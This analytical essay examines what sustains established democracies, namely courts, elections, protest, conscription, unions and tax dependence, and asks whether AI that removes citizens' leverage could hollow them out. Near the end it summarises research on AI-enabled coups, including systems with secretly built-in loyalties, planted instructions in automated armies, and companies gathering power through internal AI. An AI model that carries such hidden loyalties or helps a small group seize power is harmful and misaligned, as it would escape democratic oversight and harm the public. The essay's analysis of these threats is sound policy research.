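*Resisting democratic backsliding* (Riedl, 2025) summarises Riedl's work with Paul Friesen on thousands of attacks on democratic institutions, and the responses to them, in 28 cases of erosion since 2000. Resistance by judges was the best predictor of whether an attack failed. When the judiciary mobilised fully, the chance of blocking an attack was more than 50 percentage points higher. Officials and legislators also made a difference, though less often. Protests seldom blocked an attack directly, but they often prompted institutions to act. In Malawi, Zambia and Benin, civil society groups brought lawsuits that gave judges the opportunity to rule against the government.

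Boese and colleagues also found that democracies with strong judicial limits on the executive were less likely to start declining and more likely to survive a decline once it began. They found no such link for legislative limits. Wealthier democracies were less likely to start declining, but no more likely to survive once they had. Boese and colleagues make no firm claims about causes, and they didn't include protest in their models, so they can't show whether courts mattered more than protest did.

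Elections seem to matter more in explaining how the attackers finally lost power. The V-Dem brief finds that where a democracy avoided breakdown, voters typically removed the leaders who had attacked it, as in Brazil in 2022 and Poland in 2023. Efforts to keep elections honest contributed to almost half of the turnarounds between 2000 and 2023. Large, sustained protests were also important in many of them, although protests sometimes led to more repression. Attempts to remove a leader by irregular means were the most likely to end in a breakdown of democracy.

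The ranking therefore depends partly on what researchers count. Courts will rank higher if researchers count blocked laws, because a court can strike down a law but usually can't replace the government. An election can replace the government, though it may come three years after the law, so elections will rank higher in a study of changes of government. Protesters can't strike down a law or replace a government without someone else's help.

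Courts and elections also work better when the ruling party is not too strong. Riedl reports that resistance becomes much less effective when the ruling party has a legislative supermajority. Judges and officials then lose their independence, and the opposition has little influence in parliament. Hungary was in this situation for most of the Orbán years, which shows why the existence of a constitutional court is little assurance that it will restrain the government.

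### Do crowds work through judges and soldiers?

So far the record seems to support the view that officials protect democracy. In each attempt that failed quickly, some soldiers or officials refused to cooperate, while the armed forces that defeated Uruguay's strikers stayed united. But officials may refuse because of what they expect the public to do. Riedl writes that public pressure gives courts, legislatures and the civil service "courage and direction". Cebul similarly writes that institutions "do not stand apart from the societies they govern".

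If they are right, studies that compare the effects of judges and protests can badly understate the effect of protests. Suppose judges resist 80 per cent of attacks that bring out large protests but only 30 per cent of the others, and that an attack fails 70 per cent of the time when judges resist and 10 per cent of the time when they don't, with or without protests. A researcher who compared only cases in which judges had behaved alike would find that protest made no difference. But 58 per cent of attacks would fail with large protests and only 28 per cent without them. If the judges were resisting because of the protests, a public that could no longer protest would lose about half its protection.

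South Korea is a real example. *What halts democratic erosion?* (Laebens and Lührmann, 2021) includes it among three countries where erosion stopped before democracy broke down. In late 2016, huge crowds protested every week to demand the removal of President Park Geun-hye. Parliament impeached her that December, with many votes from her own party, and the Constitutional Court removed her the following March. Only parliament and the court could lawfully remove her, but her party probably would not have turned against her so quickly without the protests.

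The order in which rulers attack democracy also suggests that institutions rely on public support. V-Dem finds that rulers usually go after the media and civil society first. Data that Cebul presents show that in Turkey, attacks on the press and the opposition continued throughout President Erdoğan's rule, while purges of state institutions began in earnest only after about a decade. A ruler who expected judges to resist just as strongly without a free press or an organised public would have less reason to wait before purging the courts. But the order doesn't prove that institutions rely on public support, because harassing a newspaper is also easier than purging a court.

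Officials also influence protesters. People are more willing to face soldiers who seem unlikely to shoot, and protesters are more hopeful when a court has already ruled in their favour. A third factor, such as a president's unpopularity, can make crowds larger and officials less obedient even if neither group pays attention to the other. Yoon was already very unpopular when he declared martial law, so some of his officers might have been slow to obey even if nobody had come to parliament.

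The timing of a refusal can help separate these possibilities. Seoul's crowd was in front of the soldiers when they held back, so it could have influenced them directly. Many of France's conscripts stopped obeying before the general strike, but they knew how their families and most other voters felt about Algeria. Georgia's chief election official refused Trump while he was receiving threats for upholding the count. In Brazil, the commanders who later testified that they had refused to support Bolsonaro could also see crowds, but those crowds were camped outside army bases demanding a coup. The commanders may still have considered how the 60 million Brazilians who had voted for Lula would react, but their refusal alone doesn't show that they did.

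## What happened where citizens lost military or economic leverage?

No established democracy has lost every means of popular pressure, but many have lost some. Since the 1960s, most rich democracies have stopped relying on conscripts, at least for a time, and their unions have shrunk. A few democracies get much of their revenue from oil or diamonds, so they depend less on taxing wages. In each case, we can check whether voters could still remove the government, and whether it did less for ordinary people once it needed them less.

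### When armies needed everyone

Mass armies are fairly recent. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, studied thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. Before the railway, armies mostly fed themselves from the land they marched through, so a force of millions would soon have starved. Trains could carry food and ammunition, and the telegraph let generals command from far away, so states could put a tenth of their people in uniform. The average great-power army in wartime grew from about 180,000 in the eighteenth century to 2.8 million in the twentieth.

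Precision weapons then made large armies less useful. Effective cruise missiles arrived around 1970, and after that the share of the population that great powers mobilised for war fell to about its level before 1859, when France first made major use of railways in a campaign. Onorato and colleagues are more cautious about this second change because great powers have fought few wars since 1970. Countries that acquired cruise missiles may also have wanted smaller armies anyway.

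Ferejohn and Rosenbluth argue in *Forged Through Fire* that mass armies gave the poor leverage, because the rich needed them to fight foreign enemies and shared power in return. Brooks's review of the book, *Democracy Is Dependent on War*, gives some of its examples. Norway and Sweden introduced universal conscription around the start of the twentieth century, and within a decade all men could vote. Britain introduced conscription in 1916 and universal male suffrage in 1918. Medieval lords, who fought with small forces of heavy cavalry, made few such concessions.

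In NYU Law's *A Fighting Chance for Democracy*, Ferejohn fears that democracy may atrophy after the end of mass armies unless the state needs ordinary citizens for some other large undertaking. Soldiers' leverage differs from the threat of revolt because they can get concessions by refusing to serve, without trying to overthrow anyone. But conscription may also make soldiers less willing to act against the public, as it seems to have done in 1961, when French conscripts stopped obeying the rebel generals. A country that ends conscription could lose both protections.

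### Did democracy suffer when conscription ended?

The table shows when eight democracies ended or suspended conscription. EUobserver's *Austria to decide on compulsory military conscription, amid wave of European remilitarisation* gives the dates for France, Italy, Poland and Germany.

| Country | End of conscription | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1960 | Volunteers |
| United States | 1973 | Volunteers |
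| France | 2002 | Volunteers, with a new ten-month scheme |
| Italy | 2005 | Volunteers |
| Croatia | 2008 | Compulsory again, for two months |
| Poland | 2010 | Volunteers, with short training courses |
| Sweden | 2010 | Compulsory again for those selected |
| Germany | 2011 | Volunteers, but young men must register |

All eight have kept holding elections that governments can lose. Poland came closest to an exception, because its government attacked the courts and public media after 2015, but voters removed that government in 2023. Britain and the United States have also remained democracies through long periods without conscription. Britain has had it only from 1916 to 1918 and from 1939 to 1960, and the United States has used it mainly around its major wars.

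This is weaker evidence than it looks. The six countries in the table that still rely on volunteers have had about 195 years of democracy in total since they ended conscription. Even if their risk of breakdown were three times Treisman's Polity estimate for the United States, there would be a 79 per cent chance that none of them broke down in that time.

Conscription didn't reliably protect democracies either. Conscript armies carried out the coups in Greece in 1967, Chile in 1973, Argentina in 1976 and Turkey in 1980. Most of their soldiers came from the general public, but they obeyed their officers.

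Policy may have changed more than elections did. Onorato and colleagues cite research that links the mass wars of the twentieth century to more progressive taxes and a smaller share of income for the richest. Top tax rates later fell, from 70 per cent in 1980 to 37 per cent now for American federal income tax, and from 83 per cent in 1979 to 45 per cent now for British tax on earnings. The timing fits the idea that governments taxed the rich less once they no longer needed the poor to fight. But moving money abroad also became easier, and voters in both countries elected governments that had promised to cut taxes.

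### The return of conscription

Technology has reduced the need for soldiers but not removed it. Since Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, European governments have worried that they have too few soldiers for a long war. According to Realitatea's *Serviciul militar obligatoriu revine în Europa*, at least ten EU countries now have compulsory service. Lithuania, Sweden and Latvia ended it and later restored it, and Croatia's first conscripts in 17 years began training in March 2026. Denmark never ended it. Reuters' *Denmark begins extended military conscription in response to Russia, Trump* (2026) reports that service there has grown from four months to eleven and now includes women, though volunteers still fill most places. EUalive's *Austria to extend compulsory military service to nine months* reports that Austria's government moved in December 2026 to extend service from six months to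 nine.

Ferejohn and Rosenbluth's argument suggests this should give young people back some of their old leverage. So far, governments have mainly offered them money. Germany pays its volunteers around 2,600 euros a month, according to Eunews' *Reservists wanted* (2026). Croatia pays its conscripts 1,100 euros a month and favours them for public-sector jobs, according to Antena 3's *Care sunt țările europene cu serviciul militar obligatoriu și unde este voluntar*. These recruits already have the vote, so governments can't offer it as they did in 1918. But recruits could still demand other things, such as cheaper housing or a say over where the army fights.

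Some young Germans are already refusing military service. Germany received 16,869 applications for conscientious objector status in the first ten months of 2026, up from 3,879 in the same period of 2025, according to Reuters' *SPD-Fraktionsvize Möller hält Wehrpflicht-Debatte vorerst für beendet* (2026). Service remains voluntary, but parliament may make it compulsory if too few people volunteer, according to Fakti.bg's *CSU leader calls for the return of military service in Germany*. Young people who stay away may therefore bring about the conscription they could delay by volunteering in large numbers.

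### Fewer union members and fewer strikes

Workers lost leverage over the same decades. *Negotiating Our Way Up* (OECD, 2019) reports that the average share of employees in a union across OECD countries fell from 30 per cent in 1985 to 16 per cent in 2018. It was about 15 per cent in more recent OECD figures. Over roughly the same period, the share of employees covered by a collective agreement fell from 45 per cent to about a third.

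Strikes declined even more sharply in some countries. In the 1970s, the United States averaged nearly 290 stoppages a year involving at least 1,000 workers. In the 2010s, it averaged about 15. Britain lost 29.5 million working days to strikes in 1979. It lost about 2.5 million in a wave of strikes between June and December 2022, which was still the most in decades.

Union membership is an imperfect measure of workers' leverage. About two thirds of Danish and Swedish employees belong to unions, compared with about a tenth in France and the United States. Yet French unions can stop the trains. In 1995 their strikes forced the government to drop its plan to change public-sector pensions. In 2023 they brought more than a million people onto the streets, but the government raised the pension age anyway. Parliament suspended that increase two years later, when the government lacked a majority and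 needed opposition votes.

Governments in rich democracies have continued to lose elections and leave office since unions shrank. But weaker unions may have changed who wins. *From the Bargaining Table to the Ballot Box* (2018), by James Feigenbaum, Alexander Hertel-Fernandez and Vanessa Williamson, compared neighbouring counties on either side of state borders to study American "right-to-work" laws, which let employees in unionised workplaces avoid paying union fees. The laws reduced the Democratic share of the presidential vote by about 3.5 percentage points and lowered turnout. Unions had been raising money and getting their members to vote, so Democrats lost votes when unions lost income.

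### Whose wishes does policy follow?

Elections could continue while ordinary people lost influence over what governments do. The best-known evidence for this is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They collected 1,779 survey questions about policies proposed from 1981 to 2002 and checked whether the government adopted each proposal within four years. They compared the outcomes with the views of middle-income people, people near the top of the income scale and organised interest groups.

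Gilens and Page found that the government adopted a change about 18 per cent of the time when only one in five affluent people supported it, and about 45 per cent of the time when four in five did. Once they accounted for what the affluent and interest groups wanted, the views of middle-income people made almost no difference. This resembles Acemoglu and Robinson's captured democracy, in which citizens keep the vote but the rich still get their way.

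Critics replied that affluent and middle-income Americans usually want the same thing. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of both groups agreed on 1,594 of 1,779 proposals. On the other 185, the affluent got their way 53 per cent of the time and the middle-income group 47 per cent. In *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015), Omar Bashir argued that Gilens and Page's statistical method can't reliably separate the influence of groups with such similar opinions, and that their model explains little of the variation in outcomes.

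Gilens answered that people can get the policies they want without having any influence, if the powerful want the same things. He also pointed out that a count of majorities includes many proposals on which the groups barely differed, say 52 per cent support in one and 48 in the other. When the gap was larger than ten points, he found that the views of the middle no longer had a clear effect. Both sides could be right. Middle-income Americans often get the policies they want, but it's doubtful how far they could get them against the wishes of the affluent.

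European governments seem to favour the better-off too. In *Not Just Money* (2021), Lea Elsässer, Svenja Hense and Armin Schäfer studied German policy between 1980 and 2013. When social groups disagreed, decisions followed the views of people with higher incomes and higher-status jobs. Private money matters less in German elections than in American ones, so campaign spending can't be the whole explanation. In *Affluence and Influence in a Social Democracy* (2023), Ruben Mathisen found that Norwegian policy was also closer to the wishes of better-off citizens, although about half of the country's employees belong to a union. But researchers disagree about the size of this advantage. In *The Rich Have a Slight Edge*, Mikael Persson and Anders Sundell compared policy with opinion in about 30 European countries and found only a slight advantage.

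These studies don't show that ordinary people lost influence because they lost leverage. The American and German data begin around 1980, when union decline was already under way or about to start, so they allow little comparison with the years when unions were strong. Governments may have responded to citizens just as unequally in those years.

In *Reducing Unequal Representation* (2021), Michael Becher and Daniel Stegmueller compared the votes of US House members with the opinions of rich and poor people in their districts. Members responded about equally to both groups where unions were strong, but much more to the rich where unions were weak. Becher and Stegmueller attribute the difference to campaign contributions and to which party won the seat. In their account, unions influence representatives mainly by helping to elect them, which requires neither strikes nor a threat to the state.

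Pensioners also challenge the idea that governments serve only people who could hurt them. They can't strike, few could fight, and they seldom lead riots. Yet pensions are the largest item of social spending in most rich democracies, and total social spending in OECD countries rose from roughly 15 per cent of national income around 1980 to more than 20 per cent in the 2020s. Much of that increase reflects ageing populations, but governments could have cut pensions and mostly chose not to. Pensioners vote in large numbers, which seems to be enough to protect their pensions as long as elections decide who governs, but their example doesn't show who would defend their votes if a government stopped counting them.

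### Governments that live off oil

Political scientists use the term "rentier state" for a country whose government gets its money from natural resources such as oil, and so needs less from its people. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argue that rentier states lose the incentive to look after their citizens, and that governments funded by taxes on AI could lose it too. They wrongly claim that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Gulf monarchies typically spend heavily on public jobs, subsidies and services for their citizens while giving them little political power. The worry for democracy is that a government that doesn't have to tax people can buy their consent.

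In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross suggested three ways oil might hinder democracy. Governments with oil can keep taxes low and spend generously, so people have less reason to demand a say in how they are governed. These governments can also pay for stronger security forces. And an oil economy needs fewer factory and office workers, the people who elsewhere formed unions and pressed for the vote.

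In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the claim that oil generally makes countries less democratic. Oil-rich countries might be undemocratic for reasons that predate their oil, so Haber and Menaldo traced countries back to before they had oil, some as far as 1800, and compared them with similar countries that never found it. They found no such general tendency.

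Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) by reanalysing Haber and Menaldo's data. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Many governments then took over their oil industries, and Andersen and Ross found that since then, oil wealth has made dictatorships less likely to become democracies. This is a good answer to a study that averages over two centuries, but it concerns whether dictatorships end and is much weaker evidence about whether old democracies survive.

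Norway is the usual example of a democracy that survived oil wealth, but its citizens lost very little leverage, so it is weak evidence of what happens when citizens do lose it. Norway was already a democracy when it began producing oil in 1971, and its governments have lost elections regularly since, most recently in 2021. The government still depends on taxpayers. It puts its oil revenue into a fund invested abroad, and a budget rule limits what ministers may spend to about 3 per cent of the fund a year. Withdrawals pay for about a fifth to a quarter of the budget, and taxes on work, consumption and business pay for most of the rest. Norway also kept conscription and extended it to women.

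Botswana is a poorer country that depends heavily on diamonds. The party that had governed it since independence in 1966 lost badly in October 2024, and the president conceded within days. Diamond revenue hadn't protected the government from losing an election, although sales had slumped beforehand and the state was short of money.

In Venezuela, by contrast, democracy weakened. The country had held competitive elections since 1958, and oil paid for much of the government's spending. In December 2002 managers and workers at the national oil company joined a strike to force out the elected president, Hugo Chávez. Oil production collapsed for several weeks. The army and many poorer Venezuelans stayed with Chávez, who dismissed about 18,000 of the company's employees, restored much of the output and went on to weaken the courts and the press. The oil workers could cut off the government's income,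 but there were few enough of them for Chávez to replace. The case also fits neither side's argument well, because the strikers were trying to remove an elected president.

### Do armed citizens protect democracy?

Von Knebel reports little correlation worldwide between a heavily armed citizenry and democracy, although some Americans argue that private guns keep governments honest because officials know that armed citizens could resist them. The Small Arms Survey estimates that in 2017 civilians owned about 120 guns per 100 people in the United States and 53 in Yemen, which was in a civil war, but only 0.3 in Japan and 0.2 in South Korea. The South Koreans who gathered outside parliament in December 2024 had almost no guns, which may have made them safer, since soldiers are more likely to shoot when they fear being shot.

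Guns may also be too weak to matter against a modern army. Libyans owned about 15 guns per 100 people in 2007, but, as a journalist quoted by von Knebel points out, they still needed NATO's air force to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi in 2011. Defenders of the argument answer that even citizens who couldn't win could deter a government from repression by making it difficult and dangerous enough. That is possible, but a large effect of this kind would probably produce a clearer pattern across countries.

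Von Knebel concludes from this evidence that elites' fear of being overthrown was unlikely to be the main cause of modern democracy. That conclusion goes too far, because strikers and crowds have removed rulers without private guns.

### What each country kept

All these countries lost one kind of leverage but kept others. Germany ended conscription, but its government still gets most of its revenue from taxes and contributions paid by workers. The United States also ended conscription, and its unions are weak, but taxes on individuals' incomes and wages supply more than four fifths of federal revenue, and millions of people can still march in protest. Japan's citizens have few guns, but they staff the country's offices and factories.

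Suppose a ruler would gain 20 by cancelling elections, but would lose 9 each from strikes, tax refusal, mass protest and disobedient conscripts, or 36 in total. If citizens could no longer use one of these four forms of resistance, he would still lose 27, so he would keep holding elections. Four countries could each lose a different form and all remain democracies, and a researcher might conclude that none of the four mattered. But in a country that had lost any two, the ruler would lose only 18 by cancelling elections, so he would cancel them.

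Suppose that in another country, judges, officials and the ruler's own party would impose a loss of 25 on him even if the public did nothing. Its citizens could lose all four kinds of leverage and still have elections. As long as each country has lost only one kind, both have the same record of holding elections. The survival of these democracies therefore shows that each could do without the kind of leverage it lost, but not that citizens could safely lose all four.

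The losses also came slowly, which makes their effects harder to see. A politician who began a career in the 1970s had watched strikes bring down governments, and might still fear them long after unions had become too weak to do it again.

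## Would AI that made revolt impossible hollow out an established democracy?

Citizens of old democracies have so far lost their leverage slowly and mostly one kind at a time. Artificial intelligence (AI) could remove several kinds at once, because similar technology might monitor crowds, guide weapons, replace workers and process government paperwork. Citizens could lose the ability to organise secretly, or any chance of defeating the police and army. Strikes could stop hurting the economy, and rulers could stop needing soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders.

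### How far has each loss gone?

Surveillance has advanced furthest. Watching a whole population used to take huge numbers of informants and clerks. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI greatly reduces the cost and labour. Governments can also use the information for predictive policing, to act against opponents before they do anything. Boix's *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* (2021) reports that China had 176 million surveillance cameras by 2017, many of which could turn the features of passers-by into data. Democracies also buy these systems. In 2019, the political scientist Steven Feldstein found that at least 75 of 176 countries were using AI for surveillance, including about half of the advanced democracies.

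The little measured evidence of how AI surveillance affects protest comes from China. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) cites work by Martin Beraja and three co-authors, who found that local governments bought facial recognition technology in response to unrest, and that the purchases quelled it. But this evidence concerns local unrest under a dictatorship that already censored and arrested organisers. It doesn't show that cameras could stop millions of people who all learned on the same evening that their government had cancelled an election.

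Surveillance can let a government stop a crowd from forming, so that it doesn't have to defeat one. In the earlier example based on Little and colleagues' model, 10 of 100 citizens always protest, and 50 moderates join if they expect at least 50 others. Each moderate can expect 59 others, so all 60 people come. Suppose the police use phone records to find the 10 committed protesters and detain them beforehand, and everyone knows it. Each moderate can then expect at most 49 others and stays at home, so the government has prevented a protest of 60 people by detaining 10. Boix adds that such targeted repression costs a government less than indiscriminate repression and is less likely to provoke a backlash.

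Governments have automated force less against citizens than on the battlefield. By most estimates, drones cause the majority of casualties in Russia's war against Ukraine, but people steer most of the drones, and both armies still need hundreds of thousands of soldiers. Some police forces have begun to use drones against crowds. In February 2024, police in the Indian state of Haryana dropped tear gas from drones on protesting farmers. Some of the farmers flew kites to try to snag the drones. No government is confirmed to have put down an uprising with weapons that select their own targets.

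Strikes can still do great damage. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) put labour's share of American income at around 60 per cent for over a century, while Boix cites a fall from about 64 to 58 per cent since the mid-1980s. On either figure, the economy depended heavily on people's work when AI began to spread. In *When We Are No Longer Needed*, von Knebel (2025) expects strikes to lose their force once an AI system is cheaper and more capable than the worker it replaces. He adds that this isn't inevitable, because some earlier inventions made workers more productive, which strengthened their bargaining position.

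Governments also still need people who could refuse an order. Europe's return to conscription suggests that armies are far from able to replace soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI systems already draft contracts and analyse legal documents, but judges still decide cases and police officers still make arrests. As of late 2026, AI has made it harder to organise in secret but has affected the other three much less. The arguments that follow are mostly about what would happen if AI went further.

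### Could AI help citizens coordinate?

AI could also make citizens harder to cheat. In Fearon's second model, a ruler can rob people one at a time because each person sees only her own share. An AI system that compared millions of payment records or polling-station counts could show people how many others had lost out, without waiting for the next election. It could also read a long bill and point out the clause that weakens a court. This would help most against the small steps that Fearon thought citizens would fail to notice.

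It would work only if citizens trusted the same information and knew that others trusted it too. A government could use AI to produce thousands of false reports. People who couldn't tell which reports their neighbours believed would again be unsure whether anyone else would turn out.

Earlier digital tools have a mixed record. In 2010 Larry Diamond called the internet a "liberation technology" because it let people expose wrongdoing and mobilise protest. By 2021, Boix found little evidence in the research that digital technologies had helped opposition movements democratise authoritarian regimes. Some later cases are more encouraging. In September 2025, after Nepal's government blocked most of the big social media sites and police shot protesters, crowds forced the prime minister to resign. Protesters then used Discord, a chat service, to debate who should lead an interim government, and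 the woman they favoured got the job. But the protesters had brought down an elected government, and dozens of people died in the streets.

Weapons, like information, could spread. Von Knebel cites a prediction that fully autonomous weapons will become widely available outside governments within two decades. Rulers might then have to keep appeasing the public. But weapons common enough to do this would also reach terrorists and private armies, so the same weapons that protect citizens from their government might put them in more danger from everyone else.

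### From the origins of democracy to its survival

The simplest argument that AI endangers democracy starts from Acemoglu and Robinson's account of how voting rights spread. Crowded cities, large factories and mass armies made unrest dangerous and expensive for industrial elites. They also benefited from moderate redistribution, because tax-funded schools gave them better workers. If machines did the work and suppressed the protests, elites would lose both reasons to make concessions. They would also have more to fear from elections, because most voters might live on welfare payments and want them raised.

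This explains why a dictatorship with an automated economy might never become a democracy, but it doesn't by itself show that an existing democracy would end. The British elite of 1832 already held power and had to decide whether to share it. In an established democracy, a rich elite that wanted to rule alone would first have to take power from an elected government, which has its own police and army.

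Carvalho tries to supply this step. He argues that rich and poor have always depended on each other, even under feudalism, when lords needed peasants to grow their food. AI and robots could end that dependence, leaving elites with no material interest in other people's health or education. Elites could also gain political power. If displaced workers paid less income tax, the government would have to raise more from AI companies, which could demand a say in how it spent the money. Companies could also punish opponents by denying them access to the best systems.

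Carvalho presents this as an unlikely catastrophe. It would require AI and robots to replace nearly all human labour, which hasn't happened anywhere. The companies' power also depends on advanced AI staying expensive. If many organisations could build and run it cheaply, no company could threaten a country by withholding it, though he thinks elites would still no longer need workers.

*Tearing at the Seams?* describes a different way AI could undermine democracy. Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt created modern democracy, and gives more weight to mass armies and the growing need for educated workers. He treats democracy's survival as a separate question. In his view, democracies spread and lasted because they outperformed dictatorships at economic growth, war and handling information. AI could remove each of these advantages. Machines might innovate equally well under any government,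 drones don't need motivated soldiers, and a dictator could use AI to process the amount of information that overwhelmed Soviet planners.

If this is right, automation could endanger democracy even if the threat of revolt has never mattered. But competition between countries works slowly, and it mainly explains why democracies became common. It doesn't explain why a particular prime minister leaves office after losing an election, since her country's slower growth would rarely hurt her personally. Von Knebel also lists cheaper ways to suppress and pre-empt revolts among the dangers of automation. These would matter much less if citizens' capacity to revolt didn't restrain rulers, so his argument conflicts less with the threat view than his account of democracy's origins suggests.

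Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve their people largely because they need them to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. This dependence may matter more than elections, the visible way citizens control the state. Soldiers and police can refuse orders, which limits how much a government can harm the part of the population they come from. Revolution is the last resort, and the possibility of unrest forces governments to respond to the public. A state with advanced AI could tax machines instead of workers, replace its soldiers and shut down unrest before it had any effect.

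In this account, unrest is one check among several, so the argument doesn't depend on whether revolt alone protects democracy. That makes it more plausible but also harder to test. Kulveit and colleagues' main example of a state that needs its citizens less is the oil-rich rentier state. The record of such states doesn't show clearly whether oil money undermines well-established democracies.

### What the models predict

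Theories of why democracy lasts disagree about what would happen if citizens lost the ability to revolt. In Fearon's model, nothing happens until the cost of protest crosses a threshold. In the earlier example, where ten groups share 90 out of a pie of 100, surveillance could raise each group's cost of protest from 20 to 81 with no visible effect, but any further increase would end the payments.

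Fearon assumes that a revolt always succeeds if enough people join it. Automated forces could make success uncertain, and in his model this makes citizens' influence decline before it collapses. Let *s* be the chance that a united revolt succeeds, and suppose that a failed revolt leaves the ruler in control for good. A ruler who seizes the whole pie then has some chance of keeping it in every later period, so he will honour the bargain only if it gives him a larger share. With the same discount factor of 0.9, the groups can get at most 90 × *s* percent of the pie between them.

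The threat also becomes less credible because each group has less to defend. A group receives only 9s per period, and a revolt might fail to save even that, so the group will bear a cost of at most 81s².

| Chance that a revolt succeeds | Most that the groups can receive in total | Highest cost of protest each would bear | Most they receive if protest costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90 | 81 | 90 |
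| 80% | 72 | 52 | 72 |
| 60% | 54 | 29 | 54 |
| 40% | 36 | 13 | 0 |

As a revolt's chance of success falls from 100 to 60 per cent, the ruler keeps the bargain but the citizens get less and less from it. When the chance drops just below 50 per cent, they get nothing. If the government's weapons steadily improve, they could therefore hollow out a democracy for years and then end it quickly.

Acemoglu and Robinson's coup model also predicts more danger, because the elite gains more from a coup when it expects the new dictatorship to last. In the earlier examples, democracy took a fifth of the elite's income. If most people lived on transfers and voted to take half of the elite's income, even a coup that destroyed 40 per cent of that income would be profitable. Buchheim and Ulbricht's model still implies that a full democracy would be safer, provided the people in power couldn't exclude everyone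 else.

In Przeworski's theory, whether parties would accept elections depends on who controls the automated forces, even if ordinary citizens are equally helpless in every case. If whoever held office controlled them, a governing party might win a fight 99 times in 100 and destroy only 5 per cent of the country's wealth. It would then accept elections only if it expected to win at least 94 per cent of them. If two rival parties controlled equally strong forces, each would do better to accept evenly contested elections than to fight. If the forces could not be used by any party that had lost an election, no party could gain much by fighting, so even one that usually lost would have reason to accept the result.

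### Coups that need few helpers

In several attempts to overturn old democracies, soldiers and officials who refused to cooperate did more than crowds to stop the plotters. Replacing such people with AI could be more dangerous than making protest impossible. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could let a small group seize power without the many human helpers a coup has always needed. A head of government might deploy systems loyal only to him. Developers might build in loyalties that nobody else could detect. Or a few people might have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion and cyberattacks.

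*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes other ways to take over an automated army, such as hacking it or having insiders plant instructions in it. The officer who delayed the helicopters in Seoul asked what their flight was for. An automated system would check a flight's purpose only if somebody had designed it to.

Apolte's model gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. In the earlier example, a leader who needed 20 officials and faced a powerless public had to offer each of them about 4.6 times the value of an ordinary post, assuming that each was 90 per cent reliable and had an even chance of keeping his post if the takeover failed. If AI systems did most of the work and the leader needed only three people, each 99 per cent reliable and with the same chance of keeping his post, he would have to offer only 1.02 times the value of an ordinary post. If the public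 could still stop three takeovers in four, he would have to offer those three people about 4.1 times that value. With these numbers, a leader's need for 20 officials protects a democracy slightly better than a public that can stop three takeovers in four.

### How long would good intentions last?

If politicians keep the rules because they believe in them, a democracy need not change when its citizens lose the ability to revolt. The danger comes when leaders who don't share that belief take office. Suppose the country gets a new leader every four years, and one in fifty would use automated forces to stay in power. The chance of getting at least one such leader in a century is about 40 per cent. Democracy may survive such a leader if the public can still resist, but against an automated army, citizens may have no way to reverse the first successful attempt.

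*AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) models a government that sets procedures for its officials' use of AI before an autocrat takes over. Clearer procedures make abuse easier for auditors to spot, but they also give insiders a standard method to follow. The autocrat might not have to break the law, because he can choose actions that pass every formal check and use them to gradually weaken the limits on his power. The procedures protect democracy better if courts or other bodies can quickly reverse his actions.

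Democratic values may also fade. Carvalho thinks a moral commitment to democracy is unlikely to save it, because AI would let the rich live apart from everyone else. A feudal lord dealt with stewards, clerks and blacksmiths every day and owed them customary duties. A family whose robots grew its food and cleaned its house would have fewer such ties. This is speculation, but it fits the survey finding that people become attached to democracy mainly when it works well for them. If governments that no longer needed their people served them less well, later generations would have less reason to defend democracy from inside or outside government.

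Rustow's account of habituation gives some grounds for hope, because commitment to democracy can renew itself as long as parties compete in real elections. On the normative view, then, the hollowing out would be delayed for an unknown time, possibly forever. That is less reassuring if a single leader who doesn't share democratic values can end the competition that produces them.

### Sudden takeover or hollowing out?

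A sudden takeover requires somebody who wants power and has the means to seize it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which a dictator has an army and police force of drones and robots that obey him with total loyalty and suppress any uprising. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, point out that the most advanced systems will first operate inside the companies that build them. They worry that a company could also use such systems to gather power unnoticed, which could disrupt democratic institutions gradually or abruptly.

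A democracy can be hollowed out without anyone planning it. In the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, each government hands more of its work to AI because it is cheaper and rival countries are doing the same. Crime may fall and public services may improve. But politicians come to rely on AI for advice on what laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Citizens find the results too complicated to criticise, and protest has less effect because the state depends less on their cooperation and can foresee their resistance. People still vote, but the important decisions no longer follow from what voters or even politicians want.

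This differs from Acemoglu and Robinson's captured democracy, where a rich elite knowingly gets its way. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, the elite may eventually lose control as well, so someone looking only for a group of people gaining power might miss what is happening.

Politicians would not obviously neglect voters just because the economy no longer needed them. Governments look after pensioners, who have little leverage except their votes. As long as votes decide who governs, a party that ignored most of the population should lose to one that didn't. Democracy could be hollowed out very far only if votes lost some of their influence.

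AI could hollow out an established democracy even if citizens kept the ability to revolt. One way is through money. According to Boix, the richest 0.01 per cent of American households gave between 10 and 15 per cent of federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s and 40 per cent in 2012. They gave about as much as trade unions in the 1980s and four times as much in 2012. He warns that owners of AI could use their growing wealth to drown out the majority and to get laws that keep rivals out of the market. Governments could also use AI to shape what people see and believe, so that voters never learn what they are losing.

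In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, fear of revolution forces elites to give the majority a certain minimum. If AI made revolt impossible, elites would no longer be forced to provide that minimum, so democracy could be hollowed out further. Von Knebel thinks elites might still provide basic services to keep people content, as the Gulf monarchies do, and that such a system could be very stable.

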